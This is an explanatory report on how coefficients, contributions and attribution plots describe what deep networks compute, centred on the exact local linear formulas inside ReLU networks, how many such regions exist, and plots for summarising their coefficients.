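# Local linear coefficients and attribution plots for showing how deep networks respond to their inputs

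## What pictures of feature effects show

A predictive model takes in numbers about a case, called input features, and returns an estimate, called the prediction. A bank's model might take in an applicant's income and payment record and return a credit score, while an image classifier takes in the colour of every pixel in a photograph and returns a score for each kind of object on its list. Pictures of feature effects show how the prediction depends on the features, usually as bars or curves or, for photographs, as a heatmap over the image. They matter most for deep neural networks, whose formulas are too long to read.

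The easiest model to draw is one that is a straight-line formula to begin with. Here is an invented one for credit scores:

score = 520 + 1.5 × income − 30 × missed payments

Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and the last term counts missed payments over the past two years. The intercept, 520, is the score when every feature is zero. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000 and has missed one payment. The formula gives that person 520 + 90 − 30 = 580. Ana, who earns $100,000 and has missed two payments, gets 520 + 150 − 60 = 610.

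### Coefficient, contribution and effect curve

Three different quantities can appear in a chart of this formula, and readers often take one for another.

A *coefficient* is the change in the output per unit increase in one feature while the other features stay fixed. For example, another thousand dollars of income adds 1.5 points, and another missed payment subtracts 30.

A *contribution* is the part of one prediction credited to one feature, in units of the output. It is measured relative to a *reference input*, often called the baseline. If the reference is the average applicant, Ana's income, which is 40 thousand dollars higher, contributes 40 × 1.5 = +60 points, and her one extra missed payment contributes −30. Together they contribute +30, the difference between her score of 610 and the average of 580.

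An *effect curve* shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. To draw it for income, we set the income of every applicant in the data to $20,000, leave their payment records unchanged, and average the scores, then repeat this for $30,000 and so on. The curve is a straight line only because the formula is linear, and it passes through 520 at $20,000, 580 at $60,000 and 640 at $100,000.

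| | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | +1.5 points per $1,000 | −30 points per missed payment |
| Contribution to Ana's score, against the average applicant | +60 points | −30 points |
| Effect curve | 490 + 1.5 × income | 610 − 30 × missed payments |

Judged by their coefficients, missed payments look twenty times as important as income, but income's contribution moved Ana's score twice as far. Part of the discrepancy comes from the units. If income is measured in single dollars, its coefficient shrinks to 0.0015, but its contribution is still +60. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a real example, a regression that predicts the horsepower of cars. The coefficient for length in metres is −13.13, and the one for engine displacement in cubic centimetres is 0.063, about two hundred times smaller in magnitude.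 Yet across the cars in the data, the displacement term has a standard deviation of about 92 horsepower, compared with about 6 for the length term.

Even when inputs share the same units, the one with the largest coefficient may not contribute most to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments, x1 and x2 dollars, that grow to a total of 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. Anyone deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the coefficients and choose the second. But if the investor started with $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. The right measure depends on whether the question is about the next dollar or the money already invested.

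The choice of reference matters as much, so a contribution chart is incomplete unless it states its reference. Measured against zero income and zero missed payments, Ana's contributions become +150 and −60, and the intercept accounts for the remaining 520 points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual options: an input of all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of the image.

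A contribution of zero is also easy to misread, because the feature can still affect the prediction. The average applicant has missed one payment, so an applicant who has also missed one gets a contribution of zero from that feature, but would still lose 30 points by missing another. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a much more general version of this. It covers any method whose contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference prediction, and which treats sums of models consistently. Users of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing on questions such as what an applicant should change to get a loan. The coefficient is a better starting point for those questions.

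Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025), Monke, Fresz and colleagues call the coefficient the "feature effect" and note that "feature importance" can mean either the coefficient or the contribution. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global". *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) does the same but warns that other authors use these words differently. More commonly, and in the rest of this report, "local" means "about one input" and "global" means "about all the data".

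### From one formula to many

A neural network builds its prediction out of small steps. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result z through a fixed function. In a ReLU network (short for rectified linear unit) that function is max(0, z), so the unit is off when z is negative and passes z on unchanged when z is positive. A very small network of this kind has two features, each spread evenly over 0 to 1 and independent of the other, and two hidden units:

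f(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) − max(0, x1 − x2)

At the input (0.6, 0.9), the first unit receives 0.5 and is on, and the second receives −0.3 and is off. Near that input the network computes x1 + x2 − 1, with a coefficient of 1 for both features and an intercept of −1. At (0.6, 0.2), the first unit is off and the second is on, so the network computes −x1 + x2. The coefficient of x1 has changed from 1 to −1, and the intercept from −1 to 0.

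Linear regression has one coefficient per feature, while a nonlinear network's coefficients can change from input to input. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature at a given input. In a ReLU network, these slopes are the coefficients of the linear formula that holds around that input, and they change only where some unit switches on or off. Even a toy network can have many such formulas. In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) built a network with two inputs and six hidden units that splits its input space into 22 regions, each with its own linear formula.

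The pictures are older than deep learning. Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet used linear regression early in the nineteenth century, according to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020). In the 1990s researchers looked for something like regression coefficients in small neural networks. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) traces the main attempts. Garson ranked inputs by the size of the connection weights in 1991, Dimopoulos and colleagues computed partial derivatives in 1995, and Lek and colleagues plotted the prediction across the range of one input in 1996, holding the others at fixed values. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) later introduced the image version, computing the gradient of a class score at a given photograph and drawing the size of each pixel's slope as a map. It started from a linear model,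 where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance, and replaced the weights with the gradient.

### Class scores and probabilities

A classification network first computes a score, or logit, for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes and a single score s, the probability of the class being scored is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). With more classes, the softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

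Contributions add up on the score scale, not the probability scale. Rousseeuw fitted a logistic regression, a linear formula for the score, to 1,000 German loan applications. For one hypothetical application, the contributions add 1.13 to the average score of 0.96, giving a score of 2.09 and an 89% predicted chance of success. The loan's purpose, a used car, contributes +1.03. That term alone would raise the probability from 72% to 88% if added to the average score, but only from 95% to 98% if added to a score of 3.

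Slopes behave the same way. In the two-class case, the slope of the probability p equals the slope of the score times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when p is 50%, about 0.01 when p is 99%, and almost zero when the network is nearly certain. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows the effect on heatmaps for an image network that identified an axolotl, a kind of salamander, in a photograph with a probability within 10^(−15) of 1. The heatmap computed from the probability failed to highlight the animal, but the one computed from the class score highlighted it.

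Simonyan and colleagues preferred class scores to probabilities when generating images typical of a class, because a probability can also go up when the scores of the other classes go down. But class scores can mislead too. In a second example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, the target class was "tiger cat" and the class-score heatmap highlighted a boxer dog, while the probability heatmap highlighted the cat. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same function of the input to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that this changes the score gradients arbitrarily, so two networks that agree on every probability can have completely different class-score maps. The slope of the difference between two class scores avoids this problem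 because the added function cancels, but the reader then has to know which two classes the picture compares.

### Local, regional and global views

A local picture describes the network at one input, and a global picture describes it across all the data. The two can differ because of *interaction*, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In the two-neuron example, raising x1 from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the output by 0.6 when x2 is 0.9 and lowers it by 0.6 when x2 is 0.1, so x1 appears to have no effect when the two cases are averaged.

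An otherwise linear formula can include interactions between features. *Design of synthetic bacterial communities for predictable plant phenotypes* describes this for features that are either on or off. If there are no interactions, switching feature i on changes the output by a fixed weight w_i. Interactions add a further amount for each other feature that is on, so no single number can describe the effect of feature i.

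Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, trained a network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in a city scheme from the time, the weather and the calendar. On working days its predictions peak twice, at the commuting hours, and on other days they have a single leisure peak. One curve for the hour of the day mixes the two patterns and fits neither. A regional plot instead draws a separate curve for each part of the data in which the feature's effect is more or less uniform. The software searched for such parts automatically and split first on whether the day was a working day, then on temperature for days off and on the year for working days. This reduced the typical spread of individual curves around the average curve from 96 rentals to 55, which is a large improvement, but the curves still don't show the remaining variation.

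Another argument for the regional view is that some local methods are less dependable than they look. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested two popular ones, LIME and local Shapley values, on problems where the features that matter at each input were known. Both could fail even when the features were independent and the estimation was perfect. However, a regional view requires someone to choose the regions, which the same paper names as a key difficulty of its own method.

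### Correlated features

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* uses wage data in which age and years of work experience are strongly correlated, meaning they tend to rise and fall together. The coefficient for age describes how wages change as workers get older while their experience stays the same, but the data contain few examples of this.

Correlation can also make coefficients look misleadingly large. Rousseeuw replaced two features, the length of the loan in months and the number of borrowers, with their sum and their difference, which had a correlation above 0.99. The predictions did not change, but in the plot the two new terms spread more widely than the total prediction and mirrored each other, because they mostly cancelled out. Large opposite bars on two related features are therefore a reason for suspicion.

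A coefficient also does not establish a cause. Molnar and colleagues give the example of wet ground, which helps predict tomorrow's weather because it carries information about today's. A model may correctly give wet ground a large coefficient, even though wetting the ground will not make it rain.

### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how well a picture agrees with what the network computes. A picture can be faithful even when the network is wrong about the world. It can also look plausible without being faithful, as when a heatmap highlights the dog in a photograph but the network relied on the grass behind it.

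Some pictures of feature effects are exact, but only within a limited region. The two-neuron example equals x1 + x2 − 1 at (0.6, 0.9) and around it, until one of the units switches. At (0.6, 0.2), the same formula gives −0.2, but the network's output is −0.4.

A global picture can be judged by how much of the variation in the network's predictions its curves reproduce. In the bicycle example, one global curve per feature reproduces 70.3% of the variation, which leaves out nearly 30%. Regional curves raise the share to 90.2%.

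## The exact linear formula inside each region of a ReLU network

Like the two-neuron example, a ReLU network with many layers and thousands of units follows a single exact linear formula near almost any input. We can compute this formula using only matrix multiplication.

### Multiplying the layers through

Suppose a network has two hidden layers, and let x be its list of features. The matrix W1 holds the weights of the first hidden layer, and b1 holds the constants that its units add. W2 and b2 are the weights and constants of the second layer, and w3 and b3 those of the output. The units of the first layer receive

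z1 = W1 x + b1

and pass on max(0, z1), entry by entry. This maximum is the only step that is not linear. Sudjianto and colleagues replace it with a *diagonal matrix*, a square table of numbers that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal. The matrix D1 has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by 1 keeps a unit's value and multiplying by 0 removes it, so max(0, z1) is the same as D1 z1. The second layer therefore receives

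z2 = W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2

and the output is w3 D2 z2 + b3. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain x gives

f(x) = (w3 D2 W2 D1 W1) x + (w3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + w3 D2 b2 + b3)

The first bracket is a row of coefficients, one per feature. The second bracket is a single number, the intercept. Each additional hidden layer adds a weight matrix and a diagonal matrix to the product.

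A feature's coefficient is also a sum over paths through the network. Each path from the feature to the output that runs only through units that are on contributes the product of its weights. If every unit in some layer is off, there are no such paths, and the prediction is constant across the region. A classification network has one row of coefficients per class, and the formula gives the class scores, not the probabilities.

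The coefficients equal the gradient because the network and the formula agree everywhere near a point inside the region, so they have the same slopes there. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients during training, multiplies the same matrices as the formula, since the slope of max(0, z) is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off. Any software that can train the network can therefore also return its coefficients. The intercept is the output minus the sum of each coefficient times its feature value. For a network with several outputs, Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, identify the region's matrix of coefficients with the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every feature.

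The exceptions are inputs on the boundary between regions, where some unit receives exactly zero. Counting that unit as on or off gives the same output but usually different coefficients, so the gradient does not exist there, and software uses the coefficients from one side by convention.

### The two-neuron example in full

The two-neuron example has one hidden layer. Its first unit has weights (1, 1) and constant −1, its second has weights (1, −1) and constant 0, and the output is the first unit minus the second. Let s1 be 1 when the first unit is on and 0 when it is off, and let s2 be the same for the second unit. The matrix product then gives a coefficient of s1 − s2 for x1, a coefficient of s1 + s2 for x2, and an intercept of −s1.

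| First unit | Second unit | Part of the square | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | Top | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Off | On | Bottom | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| On | On | Right | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The first unit switches along the line x1 + x2 = 1 and the second along x1 = x2. These lines are the two diagonals of the square, so they cut it into four triangles of equal area. Because the inputs are spread evenly over the square, each region contains a quarter of them.

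At (0.9, 0.6), the units receive 0.5 and 0.3, so both are on and the input lies in the right-hand region. The formula there, 2 × x2 − 1, gives 0.2, the same as running the network directly (0.5 − 0.3). The coefficient of x1 is zero even though x1 feeds into both units, because raising x1 increases both by the same amount and the output subtracts one from the other.

We can also calculate how far an input can move in any direction before the formula changes. The distance from an input to a unit's boundary is the absolute value of the number the unit receives, divided by the Euclidean norm of the unit's coefficients. At (0.9, 0.6), this distance is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, for the first unit and 0.3/√2, or about 0.21, for the second, so any move shorter than 0.21 leaves the formula unchanged. The same calculation works for every hidden unit in a deeper network if each unit's coefficients are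 taken with respect to the original features.

A longer move might cross the line x1 = x2 into the top region, where the coefficients change from (0, 2) to (1, 1). The output does not jump, because the second unit's value is exactly zero on the line where it switches off. The change in the coefficients is (1, −1), a multiple of the second unit's weights. At every boundary where a single unit switches, the coefficients change by some multiple of that unit's coefficients, since any other change would make the output discontinuous along the boundary.

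### Why every region is convex

Each region is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A unit in the first hidden layer is on when a linear function of the features is positive, which is true on one side of a flat boundary. Fixing the state of every first-layer unit therefore confines the input to an area with flat sides. Within that area, the second-layer units also receive linear functions of the features, so their states add more flat boundaries, and the same happens in each later layer. These cuts produce the regions, and cutting a convex set along a flat boundary leaves convex pieces. If two loan applicants produce the same activation pattern, the same formula therefore holds for every applicant on the straight line between them.

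The boundary of a deeper unit can bend across the input space. Suppose we add a second hidden layer to the two-neuron example, with one unit whose input is f(x1, x2) − 0.4. This unit switches where f equals 0.4, which is along x1 + x2 = 1.4 in the top region and along x2 = 0.7 in the right-hand region. The two pieces meet at (0.7, 0.7), on the boundary of a first-layer unit. In the left and bottom regions f is never positive, so the new unit stays off. The four regions become six, all convex.

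Some on/off patterns never occur. Sattelberg and colleagues give an example with two units, where the first is on when x + y is above −1 and the second is on when x + y is above 0. No input can turn on the second without the first, so only three of the four patterns occur.

Neighbouring regions can also share a formula, for example when a later layer is entirely off on both sides of the boundary. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) therefore distinguishes activation regions, which have one activation pattern, from linear regions, which are the largest connected areas with one formula. A linear region can consist of several activation regions and need not be convex. For typical weights, the number of linear regions is close to the number of activation regions, and many papers use the terms interchangeably.

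### Extracting the formulas from a trained network

A network can have far more regions than anyone could list, but most of them contain no data. The procedure of Sudjianto and colleagues looks only at those that contain training cases:

1. Run every training case through the network and record which hidden units are on.
2. Collect the distinct activation patterns, and note which cases share each one.
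3. For each pattern, compute the coefficients and intercept from the matrix product.

The resulting local linear models together reproduce the network's output on every training case. Sudjianto and colleagues tried the method on four data sets, training on 80% of each.

| Data set | Features | Training cases | Hidden layers | Regions with training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 1 | 1,600 | 4 of 40 units | 64 |
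| Two concentric circles | 2 | 1,600 | 4 of 40 units | 530 |
| Boston house prices | 13 | about 400 | 2 of 20 units | 155 |
| FICO credit applications | 35 | about 7,900 | 4 of 40 units | 7,423 |

On the wave data, each formula covers 25 training cases on average. On the credit data, the network has nearly one formula per applicant, and more than 6,900 of the regions must contain only one applicant each. All these formulas are exact, but a list of 7,423 of them is too long to summarize the network. The next section covers plots of the coefficients, which have to work with this many formulas.

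OpenBox, an earlier method introduced in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018), covers a wider family of networks. It allows any activation function made of straight pieces, each with its own slope and intercept. Leaky ReLU, for instance, has a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU has a slope of zero. For these networks, the diagonal matrix holds the slopes of the pieces in use, and their intercepts are added to the layer's constants. The rest of the derivation is unchanged.

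OpenBox also covers only the regions that contain training data, and adds another whenever a new input falls outside them. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of training cases. For each region, it reports the coefficients and the inequalities that define the region, leaving out any that don't affect its boundary. A user can then see which features place an input in its region and how the network behaves there.

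Chu and colleagues trained a network with 22 hidden units on 20,000 points in a plane. The training points used 266 of about 4.2 million possible patterns. The researchers also compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on altered copies of an input. LIME's predictions differed somewhat from the network's on 600 test images of boots and bags, and differed greatly on 600 images of coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart. Some of LIME's predictions fell outside the range from 0 to 1, although they were meant to be probabilities. OpenBox matched the network on every image because its formulas are an exact rewriting of the network. For about half the images, OpenBox gave exactly the same coefficients as for the most similar other image, because the two lay in the same region.

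*Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) introduces Re3, short for ReLU Region Reasoning. Re3 records which ReLUs are active for a single input, computes the resulting linear formula, and multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value to get that feature's contribution to each class score. For a given input, it computes the same coefficients as OpenBox. OpenBox's published algorithm does not analyse every region, although the paper describes it as a computationally demanding method that does. Re3 also shows which hidden units carry each feature's influence, and it does not need a list of regions.

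Barua and colleagues tested Re3 on five public data sets with three small networks. The first network had one hidden layer of 8 units, the second had two layers of 8 and 4, and the third had three layers of 16, 8 and 4. All three classified more than 80% of the test cases correctly. The last three columns give the number of regions Barua and colleagues found in training.

| Data set | Cases | Features | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
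|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 35 |
| Wheat seeds | 210 | 7 | 26 | 33 | 52 |
| Phone motion sensors | 31,991 | 6 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 |
| Diabetes health survey | 253,680 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 |
| Spam emails | 4,601 | 57 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 |

In the diabetes survey, two thirds of the test cases fell into a single region of the one-layer network, so one formula applied to most people. The largest region of the three-layer network held only 5% of the test cases. On the spam data, the test emails fell into 507 regions of the three-layer network, and 235 of those contained no training emails. A list of regions built from the training data would omit these 235, which is a good reason to compute the formula separately for each input.

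Re3 reproduced every prediction without error. Its overall rankings of the features agreed well with those of SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 1. Agreement with LIME was weaker, and fell to 0.48 on the spam data. Barua and colleagues repeated the explanations 50 times with different random seeds, for 15 test cases from each data set. Re3 gave the same ranking every time, which was certain in advance because it has no random step. The average correlation between rankings ranged from 0.09 on the spam data to 0.73 on the diabetes survey for LIME, and from 0.51 to 0.94 for SHAP. The test shows how much noise sampling adds to these two methods, but not whether Re3's coefficients would stay similar if the network were retrained.

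Two of Re3's outputs are less exact than its coefficients. It uses the slopes of the softmax function to convert contributions to scores into contributions to probabilities, but softmax is curved, so the results describe only small changes. It also estimates how far an input can move before leaving its region, by dividing the value each unit receives by the length of that unit's weight vector. For units beyond the first layer, this measures distance in the previous layer's outputs, not in the input features. On the iris data, the median estimate was 0.145 with two hidden layers and 0.109 with three. That fits with deeper networks having smaller regions, but the figures are not safe limits for changing a feature.

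The method has difficulty with images. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, networks that took the 784 pixels directly as input had between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one per image. Adding convolutional layers in front reduced this to between 3,227 and 6,623. But Barua and colleagues applied Re3 only to the layers after the convolutions, so those coefficients refer to 128 intermediate features, not pixels.

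None of these procedures finds the regions between the data points. *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, by Dethise and Canini, presents a method for small networks that finds every region inside a box of inputs chosen by the user. The method describes the network to an optimisation solver as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit. The solver finds a pattern that some input in the box can produce, the program rules that pattern out, and the search continues until none are left. Each formula comes with the exact limits within which it holds. The method also handles convolutional layers, but Dethise and Canini say it does not scale to large image classifiers.

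### How many regions there are

A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns. For a single hidden layer, simple geometry gives the number that occur. If the layer has m units, the input has d features, and the boundaries have no special alignment (none parallel, and no more than d meeting at one point), the number of regions is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. For the two-neuron example this is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. A layer of 16 units with four features has 2,517 regions, compared with 65,536 conceivable patterns.

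Adding layers greatly increases the maximum number of regions, because a deeper unit's boundary can bend at every boundary from earlier layers. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives a bound due to Guido Montúfar. With d input features and L hidden layers of n units each, some choice of weights produces at least on the order of (n/d)^((L−1)d) × n^d regions, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. For two features and three layers of 32 units, the bound is tens of millions of regions.

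Networks in practice have far fewer regions than this. Hanin and Rolnick found that in networks with random weights, as before training, the average number of regions depends on the total number of units but hardly on the number of layers. For N units and d inputs, it is roughly N^d/d!, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. For the network with three layers of 32 units, this gives 96²/2 = 4,608. They then trained such networks to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task on which extra regions should help, and the number of regions rose by only a small factor. Their explanation is that a unit's boundary can cut through many regions only if the unit's input crosses zero many times. This requires very large or finely coordinated slopes, which ordinary training does not seem to produce.

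The estimated number of regions is still very large when there are more than a handful of features, because the number of features, d, is the exponent. For the FICO credit network, with 160 hidden units and 35 features, the same estimate gives about 10^37 regions, of which 7,423 contained training data.

Exact region counts are available for small trained networks. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start from one region, find its neighbours, then those regions' neighbours, and continue until they find no new regions. To find a region's neighbours, they solve a small optimisation problem for each hidden unit to check whether the unit's boundary touches the region. Networks with five input features and four layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions on average. For a network with eight input features and 128 units, trained on California house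 prices, they stopped the search after 8 million regions.

No method is likely to count the regions quickly for every network. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, collected six definitions of a linear region from the literature. Under all six, exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a general logic puzzle. The simple sum above does not contradict this, because the hard cases have boundaries in special alignments. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to tell whether the network computes more than one linear formula. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network whose output is zero except in a small area around each solution, so a quick test for a second formula would also show quickly whether the puzzle has a solution.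 With three or more hidden layers, even a rough estimate of the count is intractable in general. These results concern the worst possible networks, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest that networks trained in the usual way may be easier to handle.

Explaining one prediction requires only one region, and perhaps its neighbours. Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. In their networks with 5 million regions, the average was 9.8, just under the limit of 10. It is therefore feasible to list a region's neighbours and see how the coefficients change in each direction, even when listing every region is not. However, regions containing training data tended to have more neighbours than average in all three real data sets that Gaines and Bi examined, and they could not fully explain why. Despite the number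 of regions, getting from any one to any other in the same 5-million-region networks took at most about 71 boundary crossings. The theoretical limit on this number depends on the network's width and depth but not on the number of features.

The number of regions is also a poor measure of how complicated a network's behaviour is. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work on trained networks in which many neighbouring regions had similar formulas. Regions with nearly equal coefficients can be treated as one for most purposes. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montufar (2025) measure how densely the regions are packed where the data lie, and prove that this density is lower in networks that learn to represent their inputs with only a few underlying dimensions.

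### Smooth activation functions

Many networks, including most language models, use smooth activation functions. These functions, which include the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, have no sharp point at which a unit turns on. The gradient exists at every input, and the matrix product still gives it if the diagonal matrices contain each unit's activation slope instead of zeros and ones. But these slopes vary continuously with the input, so the coefficients do too, rather than staying exactly constant within a region.

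Replacing max(0, z) in the two-neuron example with a smooth version, log(1 + e^(10z))/10, shows the difference. At (0.9, 0.6) the coefficients are 0.04 and 1.95, close to the ReLU version's 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.8), which lies in the same ReLU region, they are 0.27 and 1.73. Extrapolating linearly from the first point predicts an output of 0.585 at the second, but the smooth network gives 0.569. For the ReLU version, the same extrapolation gives the exact output, 0.6.

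## Plotting coefficients from many regions

A ReLU network trained on real data can have thousands of local formulas, each with a coefficient for every feature. Sudjianto and colleagues developed several plots of these coefficients and released them in Aletheia, a Python package. As SelfExplainML's *Aletheia* (2020) shows, the user passes in a trained network's weights and some data, and the package returns the regions that contain data, with their formulas. PiML, a larger toolbox from the same group, includes most of these functions, and its user guide, PiML's *ReLU Neural Network*, explains how to read each plot. In March 2025, Sudjianto announced on the page for SelfExplainML's *PiML Toolbox* that a new package, MoDeVa, would succeed PiML. The Python package index, PyPI, has a version of MoDeVa from July 2026.

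### Four plots of the same coefficients

The two-neuron example has only four regions, so we can work out each plot by hand. The table lists each region's coefficients and average feature values.

| Region | Coefficient of x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Average x1 | Average x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Top | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

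A *local linear profile plot* covers one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis. Each region appears as a line segment whose slope is the region's coefficient, w. The segment's height at value x is w × (x − m), where m is the feature's average over the training cases in that region, so every segment is centred on zero. Sudjianto and colleagues draw only the 10 or 30 regions with the most cases. A panel underneath shows where each region's cases lie along the axis. It scales every region to the same total, so it does not show which regions have the most cases.

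For x1 in the two-neuron example, the top region's segment rises from −0.5 to 0.5 and the bottom region's falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The left and right regions have flat segments at zero. The plot shows that raising x1 may increase or decrease the output.

Centring shifts each segment separately, which adds a jump to the profile plot for x2 that the network's output does not have. At x2 = 0.5, the bottom region's segment ends at a height of 0.33 and the top region's segment starts at −0.33. Readers can therefore compare the slopes of two segments, but not their heights.

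If a network has only one feature, the segments lie side by side without overlapping. With more features, they often cross because two regions can cover the same values of one feature while differing in another.

A *parallel coordinate plot* shows the coefficients of all the features together. Each feature has its own vertical axis, and each region is a line that crosses each axis at the region's coefficient for that feature. In the two-neuron example, the right region's line rises from 0 on the x1 axis to 2 on the x2 axis, and the bottom region's rises from −1 to 1. The other two lines are flat, at 1 for the top region and 0 for the left. Every region gets one line, whether it contains one case or thousands.

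*Linear Iterative Feature Embedding* (2021) used this plot on a network with one hidden layer, trained on bicycle rentals, to compare coefficient sizes and check that each feature's effect was plausible. *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (2023) used it on a network that predicts how long a machine will run before it fails. That paper rightly warns that the lines describe only local behaviour, but it also says they show each feature's contribution to the prediction, when they show coefficients.

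A *violin plot* draws a vertical shape for each feature, widest at the most common coefficient values. PiML weights each region by its number of training cases, so the width reflects the share of cases rather than regions at each value. For x1, half the weight is at 0, with a quarter at −1 and a quarter at 1. Violin plots also smooth the data, so the shape has some width even at values that no region has, such as 0.5. Unlike the lines of a parallel coordinate plot, a violin plot does not show which coefficients belong to the same region.

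A *polar plot* has one point per region. The point's distance from the centre shows the number of training cases in the region, and its angle shows the direction of the region's coefficients. With two features, this is the direction of an arrow whose horizontal and vertical components are the coefficients. The top region is at 45°, the right region at 90° and the bottom region at 135°. The left region has no direction because both its coefficients are zero. With more features, Sudjianto and colleagues first reduce the coefficients to two numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of coefficients that vary most between regions.

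Large regions at similar angles may have similar formulas, which makes them candidates for merging. On the Boston housing data, several regions lay near 30°, 150° and 270°. On the two concentric circles, the regions pointed in every direction, as we would expect when the boundary between the classes is a circle. The angle does not show how steep a formula is, so coefficients of (0, 2) and (0, 0.2) have the same angle. Reducing 13 housing coefficients to two numbers also discards information, so two regions at the same angle can have quite different formulas.

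### Joint importance

Sudjianto and colleagues rank the features by *joint importance*, a single number for each. Suppose region r contains n_r training cases and its coefficient for feature j is w_jr. The joint importance of feature j is

JI(x_j) = (sum over all regions of n_r × w_jr²) / T

T is the total of these sums over all features and the intercept, so the importances add up to 1. The regions in the two-neuron example are equally large, so we can ignore n_r. The squared coefficients add up to 2 for x1, 6 for x2 and 2 for the intercept. Dividing by their total of 10 gives importances of 0.2 for x1, 0.6 for x2 and 0.2 for the intercept.

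All cases in a region share the same coefficients, so joint importance is proportional to the average squared slope over the training cases. Pizarroso and colleagues use the square root of this average, which also works for networks with smooth activation functions. PiML's version is described as a sum of squared coefficients, with no mention of weighting by region size. Without this weighting, a region with one case would count as much as the largest region.

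The average squared slope hides the sign of the effect. It also hides whether the effect is widespread, because a few steep slopes can dominate the average. A feature with a slope of 1 everywhere has the same average squared slope as one with a slope of 10 for 1% of cases and zero for the rest. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) similarly objects that importance measures give little information about how slopes vary across the input space, and proposes a curve that describes the distribution of slopes.

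The ranking also depends on the units. If we record x1 in units twice as large, its coefficients double to −2, 0 and 2. Its joint importance rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while that of x2 falls to 0.375, so x1 now ranks above x2, although the network's predictions are unchanged. For this reason, Pizarroso and colleagues recommend normalising the features first.

The intercept's share depends on where zero lies on each feature's scale. In the two-neuron example, subtracting 0.5 from both features would make every intercept zero, because all four formulas give 0 at the centre of the square. The joint importances would then be 0.25 for x1 and 0.75 for x2.

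A low average squared slope does guarantee a small effect. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey the mathematics. For independent features spread evenly over 0 to 1, consider the share of the output's variance that involves a given feature, either alone or through interactions. This share is at most

average squared slope / (π² × variance of the output)

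For x1, the average squared slope is 0.5 and the variance of the output is 1/8, so the limit is 41%. The actual share is one third.

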